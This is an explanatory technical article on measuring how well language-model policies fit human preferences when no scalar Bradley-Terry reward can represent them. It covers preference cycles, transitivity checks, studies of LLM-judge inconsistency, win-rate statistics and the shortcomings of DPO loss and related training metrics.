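# Measuring how well a policy fits human preferences without a Bradley-Terry reward model

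## Preferences, policies and what the Bradley-Terry model assumes

Developers commonly finish training a language model by showing people pairs of its responses and asking which one they prefer. To measure how well the trained model fits those preferences, they usually turn the comparisons into a reward model, a function that gives every response a single number for its quality, and score the trained model by the average reward of its responses. This works as long as one number per response can account for the preferences, but sometimes no set of numbers can. For example, most people may prefer A to B, most may prefer B to C, and most may prefer C to A. Other measures use the comparisons directly, without a reward model. They are based on how often a model's responses win against an opponent the evaluator picks, a pool of models, or whichever opponent does best against it.

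### Prompts, policies and the preference function

A prompt x is the text a user sends, and a response y is the text the model returns. A model can answer the same prompt in many ways, so to measure it we treat it as a policy π, which gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. The probability of response y to prompt x is π(y | x).

In the standard format for preference data, each record holds a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which describes this format, warns that the labels are not ground truth in the way that answers to sums are. A labeller may favour the longer response, or a confident but wrong one, and reasonable labellers disagree. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) breaks the process that generates the data into a distribution of prompts, two policies that supply the candidate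 responses, and the probability that a labeller prefers one response in a pair to the other. The experimenter chooses the prompts and the policies. The information about preferences comes from the labelling, which depends on who does it and under what conditions.

The preference function P(y ≻ y' | x) is the probability that y wins a comparison with y' for prompt x. The probabilities for the two orders sum to 1, and a response compared with itself has probability 0.5. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, interpret the function as the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives each annotator in the population a personal probability of choosing y and defines the preference function as the average of these probabilities over all annotators. If everyone has a fixed verdict on the pair, this average is the share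 of the population that prefers y. An estimate from m independent labels has variance p(1 − p)/m, where p is the true value. If p is 0.7, the standard error is about 0.14 with ten labels and about 0.05 with a hundred.

An average preference of 0.5 can come from people who have no opinion and choose at random, or from two equal groups with opposite preferences, each certain of its choice. Any score computed from the preference function will therefore treat the two cases alike. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone cannot recover the types of annotator behind the data, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses.

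To compare policies, average over what they write:

P(π ≻ π' | x) = Σ_y Σ_y' π(y | x) · π'(y' | x) · P(y ≻ y' | x)

and then average over prompts. In practice this means drawing a prompt, drawing one response from each policy, asking which is better, and repeating. The long-run share of comparisons that π wins is P(π ≻ π').

Averaging of this kind can make policies beat one another in a cycle even when the responses are perfectly ordered. Munos and colleagues give an example borrowed from non-transitive dice. The responses are the numbers 1 to 9, and the larger number always wins. The first policy draws evenly from {2, 4, 9}, the second from {1, 6, 8}, and the third from {3, 5, 7}. The first beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, or with probability 5/9. The second beats the third with the same probability, as does the third against the first. If the number itself were the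 reward, all three policies would have the same average reward, 5.

### The formula and how training uses it

The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952 and is at home in the rating of players. As *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the idea, each player has a fixed ability, chance enters in the individual game, and the results of many games allow an estimate of the ability. Give each item a positive strength s. Item i then beats item j with probability s_i / (s_i + s_j). Writing s = e^r turns strengths into rewards that can take any value, and for responses the formula becomes

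P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a preference probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it.

Standard training from human feedback has two steps, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) sets out. The developers first fit a reward by maximum likelihood: they adjust r until the average of log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) over the recorded pairs is as high as possible, y⁺ being the response the labeller chose and y⁻ the other. They then train the policy to maximise

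E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model from which training started. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, and τ sets how strongly divergence from π_ref is penalised. The exact solution is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ), which is the reference distribution reweighted towards outputs with high reward. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, derives its loss from the same formula.

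*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the Bradley-Terry model a useful approximation that often works well. But even when the model holds exactly, average reward and probability of winning are different quantities. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses, whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2. One policy gives the reward-0 response two-thirds of the time and the log 9 response otherwise, for an average reward of about 0.73. A second policy always gives the log 2 response, so its average reward is only about 0.69, but it has a 50/99 probability of beating the first. This happens because the first policy's occasional log 9 response raises its average reward more than its probability of winning.

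### Two assumptions in one formula

The formula's first assumption is that preferences are transitive. If A beats B more often than not, and B beats C more often than not, then r(A) > r(B) > r(C), so A must also beat C more often than not.

The Bradley-Terry model also fixes how often A must beat C, given how often A beats B and B beats C, because the odds, p/(1 − p), multiply along the chain. In Zhang and Ranganath's example, A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7. The odds are 1.5 and 2.33, and their product is 3.5, so A must beat C with probability 3.5/4.5, or about 0.778. If people chose A over C 65% of the time instead, their preferences would still be transitive, but no reward could reproduce them through this formula.

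Transitivity is a condition on any scalar reward, while the multiplication of odds is specific to Bradley-Terry. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, require only that the response preferred by a majority have the higher reward, by any margin. They prove that, if no pair is exactly tied, such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking every triple is enough to rule out cycles.

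When the odds rule fails, the fitted scores can rank players in the wrong order. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) give an example in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, which studies the chess rating that uses the same logistic formula. Player 1 narrowly beats both other players, and player 2 crushes player 3. If the probability of winning is 0.55 for each narrow win and 0.95 for the crushing one, the best-fitting scores rank player 2 first, even though player 1 usually beats both opponents.

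A proposition of Munos and colleagues explains why. The best Bradley-Terry fit reproduces each item's average probability of winning against the items in the data, but it need not get any single pair right. If all three players appear equally often, and one counts each player's 0.5 against itself, player 1 averages 0.53 and player 2 averages 0.63. If player 3 appears rarely enough, player 1 ranks first again. The same work shows that, in general, when preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry, the fitted reward depends on which policy supplied the responses that people compared. Two teams with unlimited data from the same population could therefore fit different rewards if their responses came from different policies.

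Using "general preferences" means dropping both assumptions and keeping only the preference function. The definition in *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the probability of preferring one response to another and the probability of the reverse sum to 1. Munos and colleagues fit such a function directly, with a preference model that takes both responses as input and returns a probability, so no response needs its own score.

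### How consistent people produce a cycle

A preference cycle does not need a confused person. *COMAL* offers the question of how best to spend a Sunday, with outdoor activities, a book and television as the answers. Let the population fall into three equal groups:

| Share | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | outdoors | book | television |
| 1/3 | book | television | outdoors |
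| 1/3 | television | outdoors | book |

Two thirds of the people prefer the outdoors to a book, two thirds prefer a book to television, and two thirds prefer television to the outdoors. Each person has a fixed, strict ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle because a different pair of groups makes up each majority. Social choice theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* mentions another source of cycles, in which different attributes of the responses decide different comparisons. A single judge who compares responses on three criteria and picks whichever is better on two of them can produce a cycle in the same way as the groups. Psychologists have long disputed whether individuals really do choose in cycles.

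Liu, Long and colleagues spread a population at random over the six possible rankings of three responses and find a preference cycle in about 6% of cases. They also prove that, for a panel of three or more people with random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, even if some responses are systematically more popular. In their model of unequal popularity, each response i has a weight λ_i, and a person builds a ranking by drawing responses in turn with probability proportional to weight. Across an unlimited population, response i then beats response j with probability λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j), which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The cycles in the theorem come from asking a small panel about very many responses, so how often cycles occur in real preference data still has to be measured.

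The odds rule is more fragile still under aggregation. Imagine two equal groups, each of which follows Bradley-Terry exactly. One prefers A to B at 0.9 and B to C at 0.9, hence A to C at 0.988. The other is indifferent throughout. The population as a whole prefers A to B at 0.7, B to C at 0.7, and A to C at 0.744, where the rule demands 0.845. *COMAL* states the general point, that one Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of two. (There are exceptions, the obvious one being two groups that share the same rewards.)

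Two groups of equal size can break the odds rule in this way but cannot create a cycle. Groups of unequal size can do that too:

| Comparison | Group of 60% | Group of 40% | Whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| B over C | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| C over A | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.54 |

The larger group mildly prefers C to B and B to A, while the smaller group strongly prefers the reverse order. Overall, A beats B and B beats C because the smaller group's preferences are stronger. But the smaller group is already nearly unanimous on those pairs, so its majority can be only slightly larger for A over C, and the larger group's preference for C prevails.

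*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) models human preferences as a mixture of this kind and proves a lower bound on the prediction loss of any single Bradley-Terry model, which rises as the groups differ more. The arithmetic above is a better argument that mixtures fall outside Bradley-Terry, because this bound does not establish it. Part of the loss comes from not knowing which group a labeller belongs to, and even the exact population preference function would incur that part.

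### An example with four responses

A small case with one prompt and four possible responses, A, B, C and D, is enough to compare the measures by hand. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, and all three beat D with probability 0.9. Each entry is the probability that the row response beats the column response.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
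| **B** | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| **C** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| **D** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

No reward can reproduce the table, since it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). The column for D also violates the odds rule. A and B do equally well against D, so Bradley-Terry predicts a tie between them, but A beats B with probability 0.7.

The cycle here is slightly stronger than people with consistent preferences could produce. A strict ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so in a population of fixed rankings the three probabilities sum to at most 2, or two thirds each if they are equal. They can reach 0.7 if 90% of the people divide evenly among rankings like those in the Sunday example and the other 10% choose in a cycle themselves. The table could also describe a judge, meaning whatever supplies the comparisons in an evaluation,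 that is not a population. For example, the judge could be a trained preference model or a prompted language model, and neither is necessarily consistent.

We will use this table to evaluate three policies. "Always A" gives A every time. "A or B" gives A and B with probability 1/2 each, and "A, B or C" gives A, B and C with probability 1/3 each. None of them gives D, but an opponent may.

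## Checking whether a scalar reward fits the preferences

Before choosing a measure, an evaluator has to check whether a scalar reward model can represent the preferences adequately. A reward model cannot do this for the four-response table, and fitting one shows why.

Suppose people compare all six pairs of A, B, C and D equally often. The best Bradley-Terry fit matches each response's average probability of winning. A, B and C each average (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9)/3, or 0.633, against the other three responses, so they receive equal rewards. If we set D's reward to 0, theirs is log 9, or about 2.2. The fit correctly predicts that each of them beats D with probability 0.9. But it predicts a probability of 0.5 for the three comparisons that form the cycle, where the preferred response actually wins 70% of the time.

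"Always A", "A or B" and "A, B or C" therefore all have an average reward of 2.2. But C beats "Always A" 70% of the time, while no response beats "A, B or C" more than half the time.

Uneven data can make the fit misleading. If the pair A and B appears twice as often as every other pair, A's fitted reward rises to about 2.35 and B's falls to about 2.05, while C's stays at 2.2. Average reward now ranks "Always A" first, only because people compared A and B more often than the other pairs.

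### Checks on triples of responses

The most direct checks need at least three responses to the same prompt and several comparisons of every pair, in both orders of presentation.

To count cycles, we take the majority verdict for each pair and check every triple of responses. A triple is a cycle if each response wins one comparison and loses one. The cycle rate is the number of cycles divided by the number of triples, which is n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 for n responses. Our table has four triples and one cycle, so its cycle rate is 25%.

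A judge that flips a coin also has an expected rate of 25%, because two of the eight possible outcomes for a triple are cycles. Even preferences that fit Bradley-Terry exactly can produce cycles if each pair gets only one vote. In the earlier example, where A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with 0.7, and A beats C with 0.778, single independent votes form a cycle about 19% of the time. So a raw cycle rate is weak evidence unless we know how many votes each verdict is based on.

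The direction of the cycles is more informative. Under Bradley-Terry, independent votes are equally likely to form a cycle in either direction, which is equivalent to the rule that odds multiply. In our table, single votes give "A over B, B over C, C over A" with probability 0.343 and the reverse cycle with probability 0.027. With more votes, this imbalance would become clearer, while cycles due to chance would disappear.

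A second check measures how far the observed probabilities are from the ones Bradley-Terry implies. It uses two pairs in a triple to predict the third, then compares the prediction with the observed value. In our table, A beats C with probability 0.3 and C beats B with probability 0.3, so Bradley-Terry implies that A beats B with probability 0.155, but the observed probability is 0.7. This check also catches violations without a cycle. For example, the D column implies that A and B tie, which the observed 0.7 contradicts.

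Strong stochastic transitivity lies between these two conditions. It requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C with at least the larger of those two probabilities. Any model that gives each response a fixed score and adds independent, identically distributed noise satisfies it, whatever the shape of the noise. The example with 0.6 and 0.7 fails it if A beats C only 65% of the time. In that case, replacing the logistic function with another curve would not make a scalar reward fit the preferences.

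### Comparing a reward model with a pairwise classifier

Many preference datasets contain only one pair of responses per prompt, so there are no triples to check. An evaluator can instead train a reward model and a pairwise classifier, which reads both responses together, on the same comparisons and test them on held-out prompts. If no scalar reward fits the preferences, the classifier should predict them better than the reward model does, given enough data.

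In our table, the best possible classifier picks the winner 70% of the time within the cycle and 90% against D, or 80% overall. The fitted reward model does no better than chance within the cycle, so it reaches only 70% overall. But accuracy doesn't detect violations without a cycle, because some reward still predicts every majority correctly. Log loss is the better score to compare because it also penalises wrong probabilities.

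Zhang and Ranganath trained both kinds of model on two public datasets, OpenAssistant (OASST) and Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data (HH):

| Dataset | Reward model | Pairwise classifier |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | 82.8% | 80.47% |
| HH | 81.36% | 85.16% |

They had expected this pattern because, unlike in HH, people had ranked the OASST responses to each prompt from best to worst, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

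This comparison is useful mostly as a template, because its labels came from a model and so provide little evidence about human preferences. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as a judge on each dataset, then replaced the human labels with the judge's. They report that this kind of judge agreed with 68.8% of the labels in its evaluation data. They also sharpened its probabilities by multiplying the log-odds by five, which turns a preference of 0.6 into one of 0.88. The judge read both responses together, as the classifier does, so the classifier may have had an advantage in imitating it. The gaps were also only two to four points, and the accuracies had no error bars.

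*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes another alternative to a scalar reward, a preference model called GPM. GPM represents each response by a short vector and computes the preference from an antisymmetric product of two vectors, so swapping the responses reverses the sign. It can represent cyclic preferences, and its compute grows only linearly with the number of responses, whereas a classifier has to process every pair.

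### Non-transitivity on AlpacaEval

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, applied the checks on triples to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that normally scores a model by how often a judge prefers its response to GPT-4-Turbo's. They used responses from 20 models, with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Both judges date from 2023 and are far behind current models. For each comparison, they took the judge's probability for each response and averaged it over both orders of the two responses, calling the judge twice per order.

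Their first measure, the percentage of non-transitive cases, is the share of instructions on which the judge's three verdicts about a triple of models are inconsistent. It treats small and large violations alike. If A always beats B and B always beats C, the triple counts as non-transitive whether A beats C 49% of the time or never. Their second measure, soft non-transitivity deviation, therefore compares each observed win probability with the one that Bradley-Terry implies from the other two pairs. It averages the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them over the three pairs. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match.

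The four triples of models were chosen based on the performance gaps between the first and second models and between the second and third. The "cycles only" columns come from a rerun that did not count near-even preferences as ties.

| Gaps | GPT-4-Turbo: non-transitive | Cycles only | Deviation | GPT-3.5-Turbo: non-transitive | Cycles only | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 3.98% | 0.25% | 0.112 | 21.37% | 1.12% | 0.265 |
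| Large, small | 5.96% | 1.24% | 0.134 | 22.48% | 0.25% | 0.259 |
| Small, large | 3.98% | 0.99% | 0.122 | 22.86% | 1.86% | 0.263 |
| Small, small | 8.45% | 2.86% | 0.143 | 20.87% | 1.99% | 0.263 |

With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, violations are most common when all three models are close. But most of the violations in the headline figures are not cycles. Xu and colleagues treated any preference between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie, and counted a case as non-transitive if, for example, A tied with B and B tied with C but A beat C.

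The tie rule matters most for GPT-3.5-Turbo. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the responses changed at least one of its verdicts. Averaging over both orders then pushed many preferences close to 0.5, where they became ties. Without the tie rule, GPT-3.5-Turbo has about as few cycles as GPT-4-Turbo, although its deviation stays roughly twice as high. A low cycle rate therefore doesn't prove that a judge is good, since even a judge that always chose the longer response would have no cycles.

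Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the 20 models when they averaged over instructions. A cycle appeared when they used a single call in random order: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. Smaller violations remained with balanced orders. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, so Bradley-Terry implies that GPT-4-Turbo would also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

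They then ranked the models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline. On average, 61% of the models had the same rank in any two lists, but only 20% had the same rank in all 20. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the judge's non-transitivity, but a judge that follows Bradley-Terry exactly can also produce different rankings when the baseline changes. For example, against an opponent with reward 0, the earlier policy that mixes rewards of 0 and log 9 wins 63.3% of comparisons, while its rival that always gives the log 2 response wins 66.7%. Against an opponent with reward log 9, the mixed policy wins 23.3% and the rival wins 18.2%, so their order reverses. Changes in model rank therefore cannot establish that preferences between responses are non-transitive, which is why the triples have to come from a single prompt.

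As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other, followed by a Bradley-Terry fit to the results. They compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes:

| Ranking | Spearman | Kendall | Spearman, length-controlled | Kendall, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 81.4% | 63.2% | 95.0% | 82.1% |
| Round-robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% | 86.3% |

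The tournament improves every correlation and makes the ranking depend less on any one opponent, but correcting for the judge's bias toward long responses improves the correlations much more. The final scores still place all the models on a single scale, so they would average out any cycle in the preferences.

### Measurements with newer judges

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which introduces a dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. It calls a triple untestable when one answer has already won both of its comparisons, because no cycle is then possible. Excluding these triples from the total raises the rate, so these figures may not be comparable with rates over all triples.

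Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. On coherence, Llama-3.1-70B produced cycles in 0.8% of triples, GPT-4o-mini in 1.4%, Qwen-2.5-72B in 2.2% and Mistral-Small-3.1 in 4.1%. Across the judges and the four criteria tested, between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle. Gupta and Kumar argue that the low average rates hide this inconsistency. The contrast is less surprising than it looks, because eight summaries make 56 triples, so a rate of 0.8% is already almost one cycle for every two documents. The uneven distribution of cycles across documents is stronger evidence. On coherence, the median document had none or one, while Mistral-Small-3.1 produced 17 on its worst document, out of a maximum of 20 for eight summaries.

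*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports the most demanding test, on the newest models. Seven open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 35B, chose between pairs of jokes, moral dilemmas, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. Each task had 50 items, and every pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with repeated samples. The researchers measured the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity, then simulated how large it would be if each item had a single score and any increasing function could link scores to choice probabilities. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the observed shortfall was too large for a single score to explain. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman,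 but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

None of these judges is among the strongest models of 2026, and Chawla and colleagues tested choices between short items, not chat responses. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) likewise summarises the wider literature as showing that non-transitivity is common, varies by model and task, and is worse for weaker judges. The rate for one judge on one task is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another, so evaluators should run the checks on their own judge and prompts.

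### Whether a cycle belongs to people or to the judge

A cycle in the data may come from too few votes, from the order in which the judge saw the responses, or from the preferences themselves. Collecting more votes per pair and showing every pair in both orders prevent many of the cycles that come from the first two causes.

In the closest triple that Xu and colleagues tested, nearly all the non-transitive cases occurred on instructions where swapping the order of the responses changed GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts. Swapping the order changed no verdicts on 217 instructions, and only one of those instructions was non-transitive. The other 588 included 67 non-transitive cases. Xu and colleagues conclude that order bias is not the sole cause, but in this triple only one instruction supports that conclusion. The pattern also doesn't prove that order bias caused the other 67 cases, because a judge is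 more likely to change its verdict when two responses are nearly equal. Asking the judge to reason before answering made it less sensitive to order, but the number of non-transitive cases rose from 68 to 153.

Chawla and colleagues provide better evidence that some violations of transitivity are stable. They repeated their test with the wording and order held fixed, and the violations remained significant for every model and task. But a stable cycle can still be a mistake, since the models also violated transitivity when comparing city populations, which have a correct order. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers fit a mixture of rankings. Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, came forty-first in the dominant ranking and third in some of the others.

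A preference cycle that a model judge produces repeatedly is no evidence that people have the same cycle. A score computed from that judge's choices will include the judge's mistakes as if they were human preferences, whether or not the score uses a reward model.

When labels come from people, it helps to know who gave each one. In the Sunday example, more votes from the same people would not remove the cycle, but separating the votes by person would show that no individual's choices form one. If one person's repeated choices did form a cycle, disagreement within the group could not explain it.

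Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human choices from the Moral Machine experiment, which asks whom a runaway car should spare. In the largest component, with 59% of the comparisons, the choices favoured children and pregnant women. In another, with 26%, they favoured high-status people such as doctors and executives. This is evidence that a single ranking hides disagreement among people. Such disagreement can violate the Bradley-Terry assumptions without producing a cycle.

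### When the opponent does not affect the best policy

If the checks find no violation beyond noise, the evaluator can rely on Zhang and Ranganath's proof that, under Bradley-Terry, the same policies maximise win rate against every opponent. A response with a higher reward is more likely to beat any given response, so a policy that always gives a response with the highest reward does as well as possible against any opponent.

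The guarantee covers the best policy when there is no penalty for moving away from the reference policy. It does not cover how the other policies rank, as the reversal between the log 2 policy and the policy compared with it showed.

In the four-response table, which policy is best depends on the opponent. The best reply to an opponent that always gives A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. Against an opponent that always gives D, A, B and C do equally well.

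## Win rate against a chosen opponent

The win rate of a policy π against an opponent q is P(π ≻ q), the probability that a judge prefers π's response to q's. It has the same meaning whether or not the preferences contain cycles. But the evaluator has to choose the opponent, and the score describes π only relative to that opponent.

### How to compute a win rate

The prompts are a random sample of the kind of requests the policy should handle. For each prompt, π and q each generate one response, and the judge compares the pair twice, once in each order. A verdict scores 1 if π's response wins, 0 if it loses and one half for a tie. Each prompt's score is the average of its two verdicts, and the win rate is the average score over all prompts.

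Counting each tie as half a win, as Sood (2026) also does in *From Scores to Signs*, makes the two sides' win rates sum to 1. It also pulls the win rate towards 50% when ties are common. If the judge ties on 47% of prompts and π wins 70% of the rest, π's win rate is only 61%. In a small public sample that Sood reanalysed, GPT-4.1-nano gave equal scores to 47% of 49 pairs of responses to the same prompt. The tie rate was 86% when one policy was a clone of the other, and 10% when one was unhelpful. It is therefore worth reporting the tie rate beside the win rate.

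The standard error of the win rate is the standard deviation of the per-prompt scores divided by √n, where n is the number of prompts. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most about 0.5, so the standard error is at most 5 percentage points with 100 prompts and about 2.2 with 500. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on each side, which is up to 10 points with 100 prompts and 4.4 with 500. An evaluator may need about 2,400 prompts to distinguish a win rate of 52% from 50%.

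This calculation treats each prompt as one observation. Two verdicts on the same pair are not independent, so treating 500 prompts judged in both orders as 1,000 comparisons makes the interval too narrow. Drawing several responses per prompt reduces the noise from sampling responses, but not the noise from the choice of prompts. To compare two policies against one opponent, it is best to use the same prompts and opponent responses for both and compute the interval from the per-prompt differences.

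This interval does not cover the judge's errors. When a cheap model judges in place of people, Sood proposes collecting trusted labels for a small share of the comparisons. The evaluator uses them to learn how often the trusted labels favour π at each value of the judge's score, then averages these calibrated probabilities over all the comparisons. Because the calibration is an estimate, a standard error that treats it as exact is too small. Sood suggests refitting the calibration with parts of the trusted sample left out and widening the interval to account for the resulting variation.

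### Which scores respect the preferences

Zhang and Ranganath argue that only some form of win rate makes sense as a score based on preference data. They consider any function that assigns a number to a policy, given the prompts, the preference function and an opponent, and impose two conditions on it.

Preference-consistency covers the simplest case, where there is one prompt x, the policy always gives y and the opponent always gives y'. The score must then equal h(P(y ≻ y' | x)) for some strictly increasing function h. Without this condition, a policy could earn a higher score for a response that people like less.

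Prevalence-consistency requires that if a policy answers like π₁ with probability a and like π₂ otherwise, its score is a times the score of π₁ plus (1 − a) times the score of π₂. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents. This makes each comparison count in proportion to how often it would occur. Otherwise the score could depend heavily on responses the policy almost never gives, or on prompts the evaluator did not choose.

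Any policy over a finite set of responses is a mixture of policies that each give one response every time, and prompts and opponents break down in the same way. Prevalence-consistency therefore reduces every score to an average over single comparisons, and preference-consistency fixes the value of each. The only scores that meet both conditions are

E[h(P(y ≻ y' | x))],

where the average is over prompts, responses y from the policy and responses y' from the opponent. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate.

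The choice of h can change the ranking. Suppose every response from one policy has a 0.5 chance of beating the opponent, while another policy's responses have a 0.9 chance half the time and 0.15 otherwise. The second policy has the higher win rate, 52.5% against 50%. With h = log, the first scores higher because the logarithm penalises near-certain losses heavily. If h is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, the score is the policy's average reward minus the opponent's, so average reward also meets the conditions.

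One practical reason to prefer the ordinary win rate is that it needs only one vote per pair, because the average vote across many pairs estimates the average preference probability. The other scores take the logarithm of each pair's probability, so they need that probability itself. A single vote, recorded as 0 or 1, can't replace it because its logarithm is either minus infinity or zero.

Zhang and Ranganath conclude that win rate is the only evaluation that can matter on the basis of preference data alone. Their conclusion is persuasive only to someone who accepts the averaging condition, which requires a score to be an average over all prompts. An evaluator who cares most about the worst tenth of prompts would reject that condition. The theorem also takes the opponent as given, so it doesn't help an evaluator choose one.

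### Training loss, ranking accuracy and log-probability margins

Developers often track measures that are easier to compute because they use stored pairs and need no new responses. The following three measures depend on the probabilities the policy assigns to the preferred response y⁺ and the rejected response y⁻.

The loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the average of

−log σ(τ · [log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻))]).

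Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy gives y⁺ a higher probability than y⁻. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) uses this comparison to track which pairs in Anthropic's HH data switch between right and wrong during DPO training. The log-probability margin is the average of log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻). *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) reports this margin alongside win rate.

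The four-response table shows how all three can fail. Let the reference policy give A and B half the time each, and let the stored data contain only comparisons of A with B, of which A wins 70%. With τ = 1 and ties counted as one half, the measures are:

| Policy | DPO loss | Ranking accuracy | Average margin | Win rate against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 50%, B 50% | 0.693 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
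| A 70%, B 30% | 0.611 | 70% | 0.34 | 54% |
| D 99%, A 0.7%, B 0.3% | 0.611 | 70% | 0.34 | 10% |

The measures computed on the stored pairs give the last two policies the same score, because they depend only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. Both policies have the lowest possible DPO loss, yet one almost always gives the worst response. Prevalence-consistency rules out scores like these, which ignore what the policy usually writes.

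Ranking accuracy has a further problem when preferences among A, B and C form a cycle. A policy's probabilities rank the responses, and a ranking can match at most two of the three majority preferences. The policy that chooses A, B or C with equal probability matches none of them, even though no response beats it more than half the time.

Collecting fresh responses during training does not fully fix the DPO loss. Zhang and Ranganath give an example with three responses, E, F and G, where the preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly. E beats F with probability 0.9 and F beats G with probability 0.6, so E beats G with probability 0.93. Each comparison pairs a response from the policy with one from the reference policy.

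| Policy | E | F | G | DPO loss | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 50% | 0 |
| First | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 69% | 0.87 |
| Second | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 71% | 0.86 |

The first policy has a better loss than the second, but it has a lower win rate and is slightly further from the reference. The loss can therefore improve while both quantities that training is meant to balance get worse.

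This happens because the DPO loss treats the policy as a prediction of preferences. The second policy almost never gives G, which implies that F beats G 97% of the time, when the true figure is 60%. The first policy implies only 15%, which gets the winner wrong, but the loss penalises this error less than the second policy's overconfidence. Giving F instead of G still improves the win rate.

The log-probability margin is still useful because, as Imai and colleagues point out, it needs no sampling or model judge, so it gives the same value every time and is based directly on human labels. When they calculated it separately for groups of annotators, education groups with few members tended to have margins below the overall average. The margin can therefore show which annotators' recorded choices the policy's probabilities fit, but not whether people would prefer what the policy writes. It also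 partly reflects length, since longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities.

### Expected and observed win rates after training

Even when the training objective matches win rate, the trained policy may not have a high win rate. Zhang and Ranganath tested this by comparing the win rates of trained policies with those of the exact solutions to their training objectives.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on preferred responses trains a model to imitate the winner of each pair. Suppose both responses come from the starting policy, and let p be a response's average probability of beating another response from that policy to the same prompt. If training succeeds perfectly, the new policy's win rate against the starting policy is 0.5 plus twice the variance of p across the starting policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts.

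For example, suppose the starting policy gives A, B, C and D equally often. A, B and C each have an average win probability of 0.6 and D has 0.2, so the variance is 0.03 and SFT should win 56% of comparisons. The best possible policy wins 60%. If the starting policy never gave D, A, B and C would each average 0.5, and SFT would change nothing.

The experiments started from Pythia-2.8B, trained on responses from OASST or HH. The model judge described earlier also scored the results. On OASST, SFT performed about as well as the formula predicted, as did DPO with a strong penalty for leaving the reference policy. DPO with a weak penalty fell short of the prediction, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fell far short. Replacing RLHF's learned reward with the judge's own probabilities made the result worse, so errors in the reward model cannot be the main cause of the shortfall.

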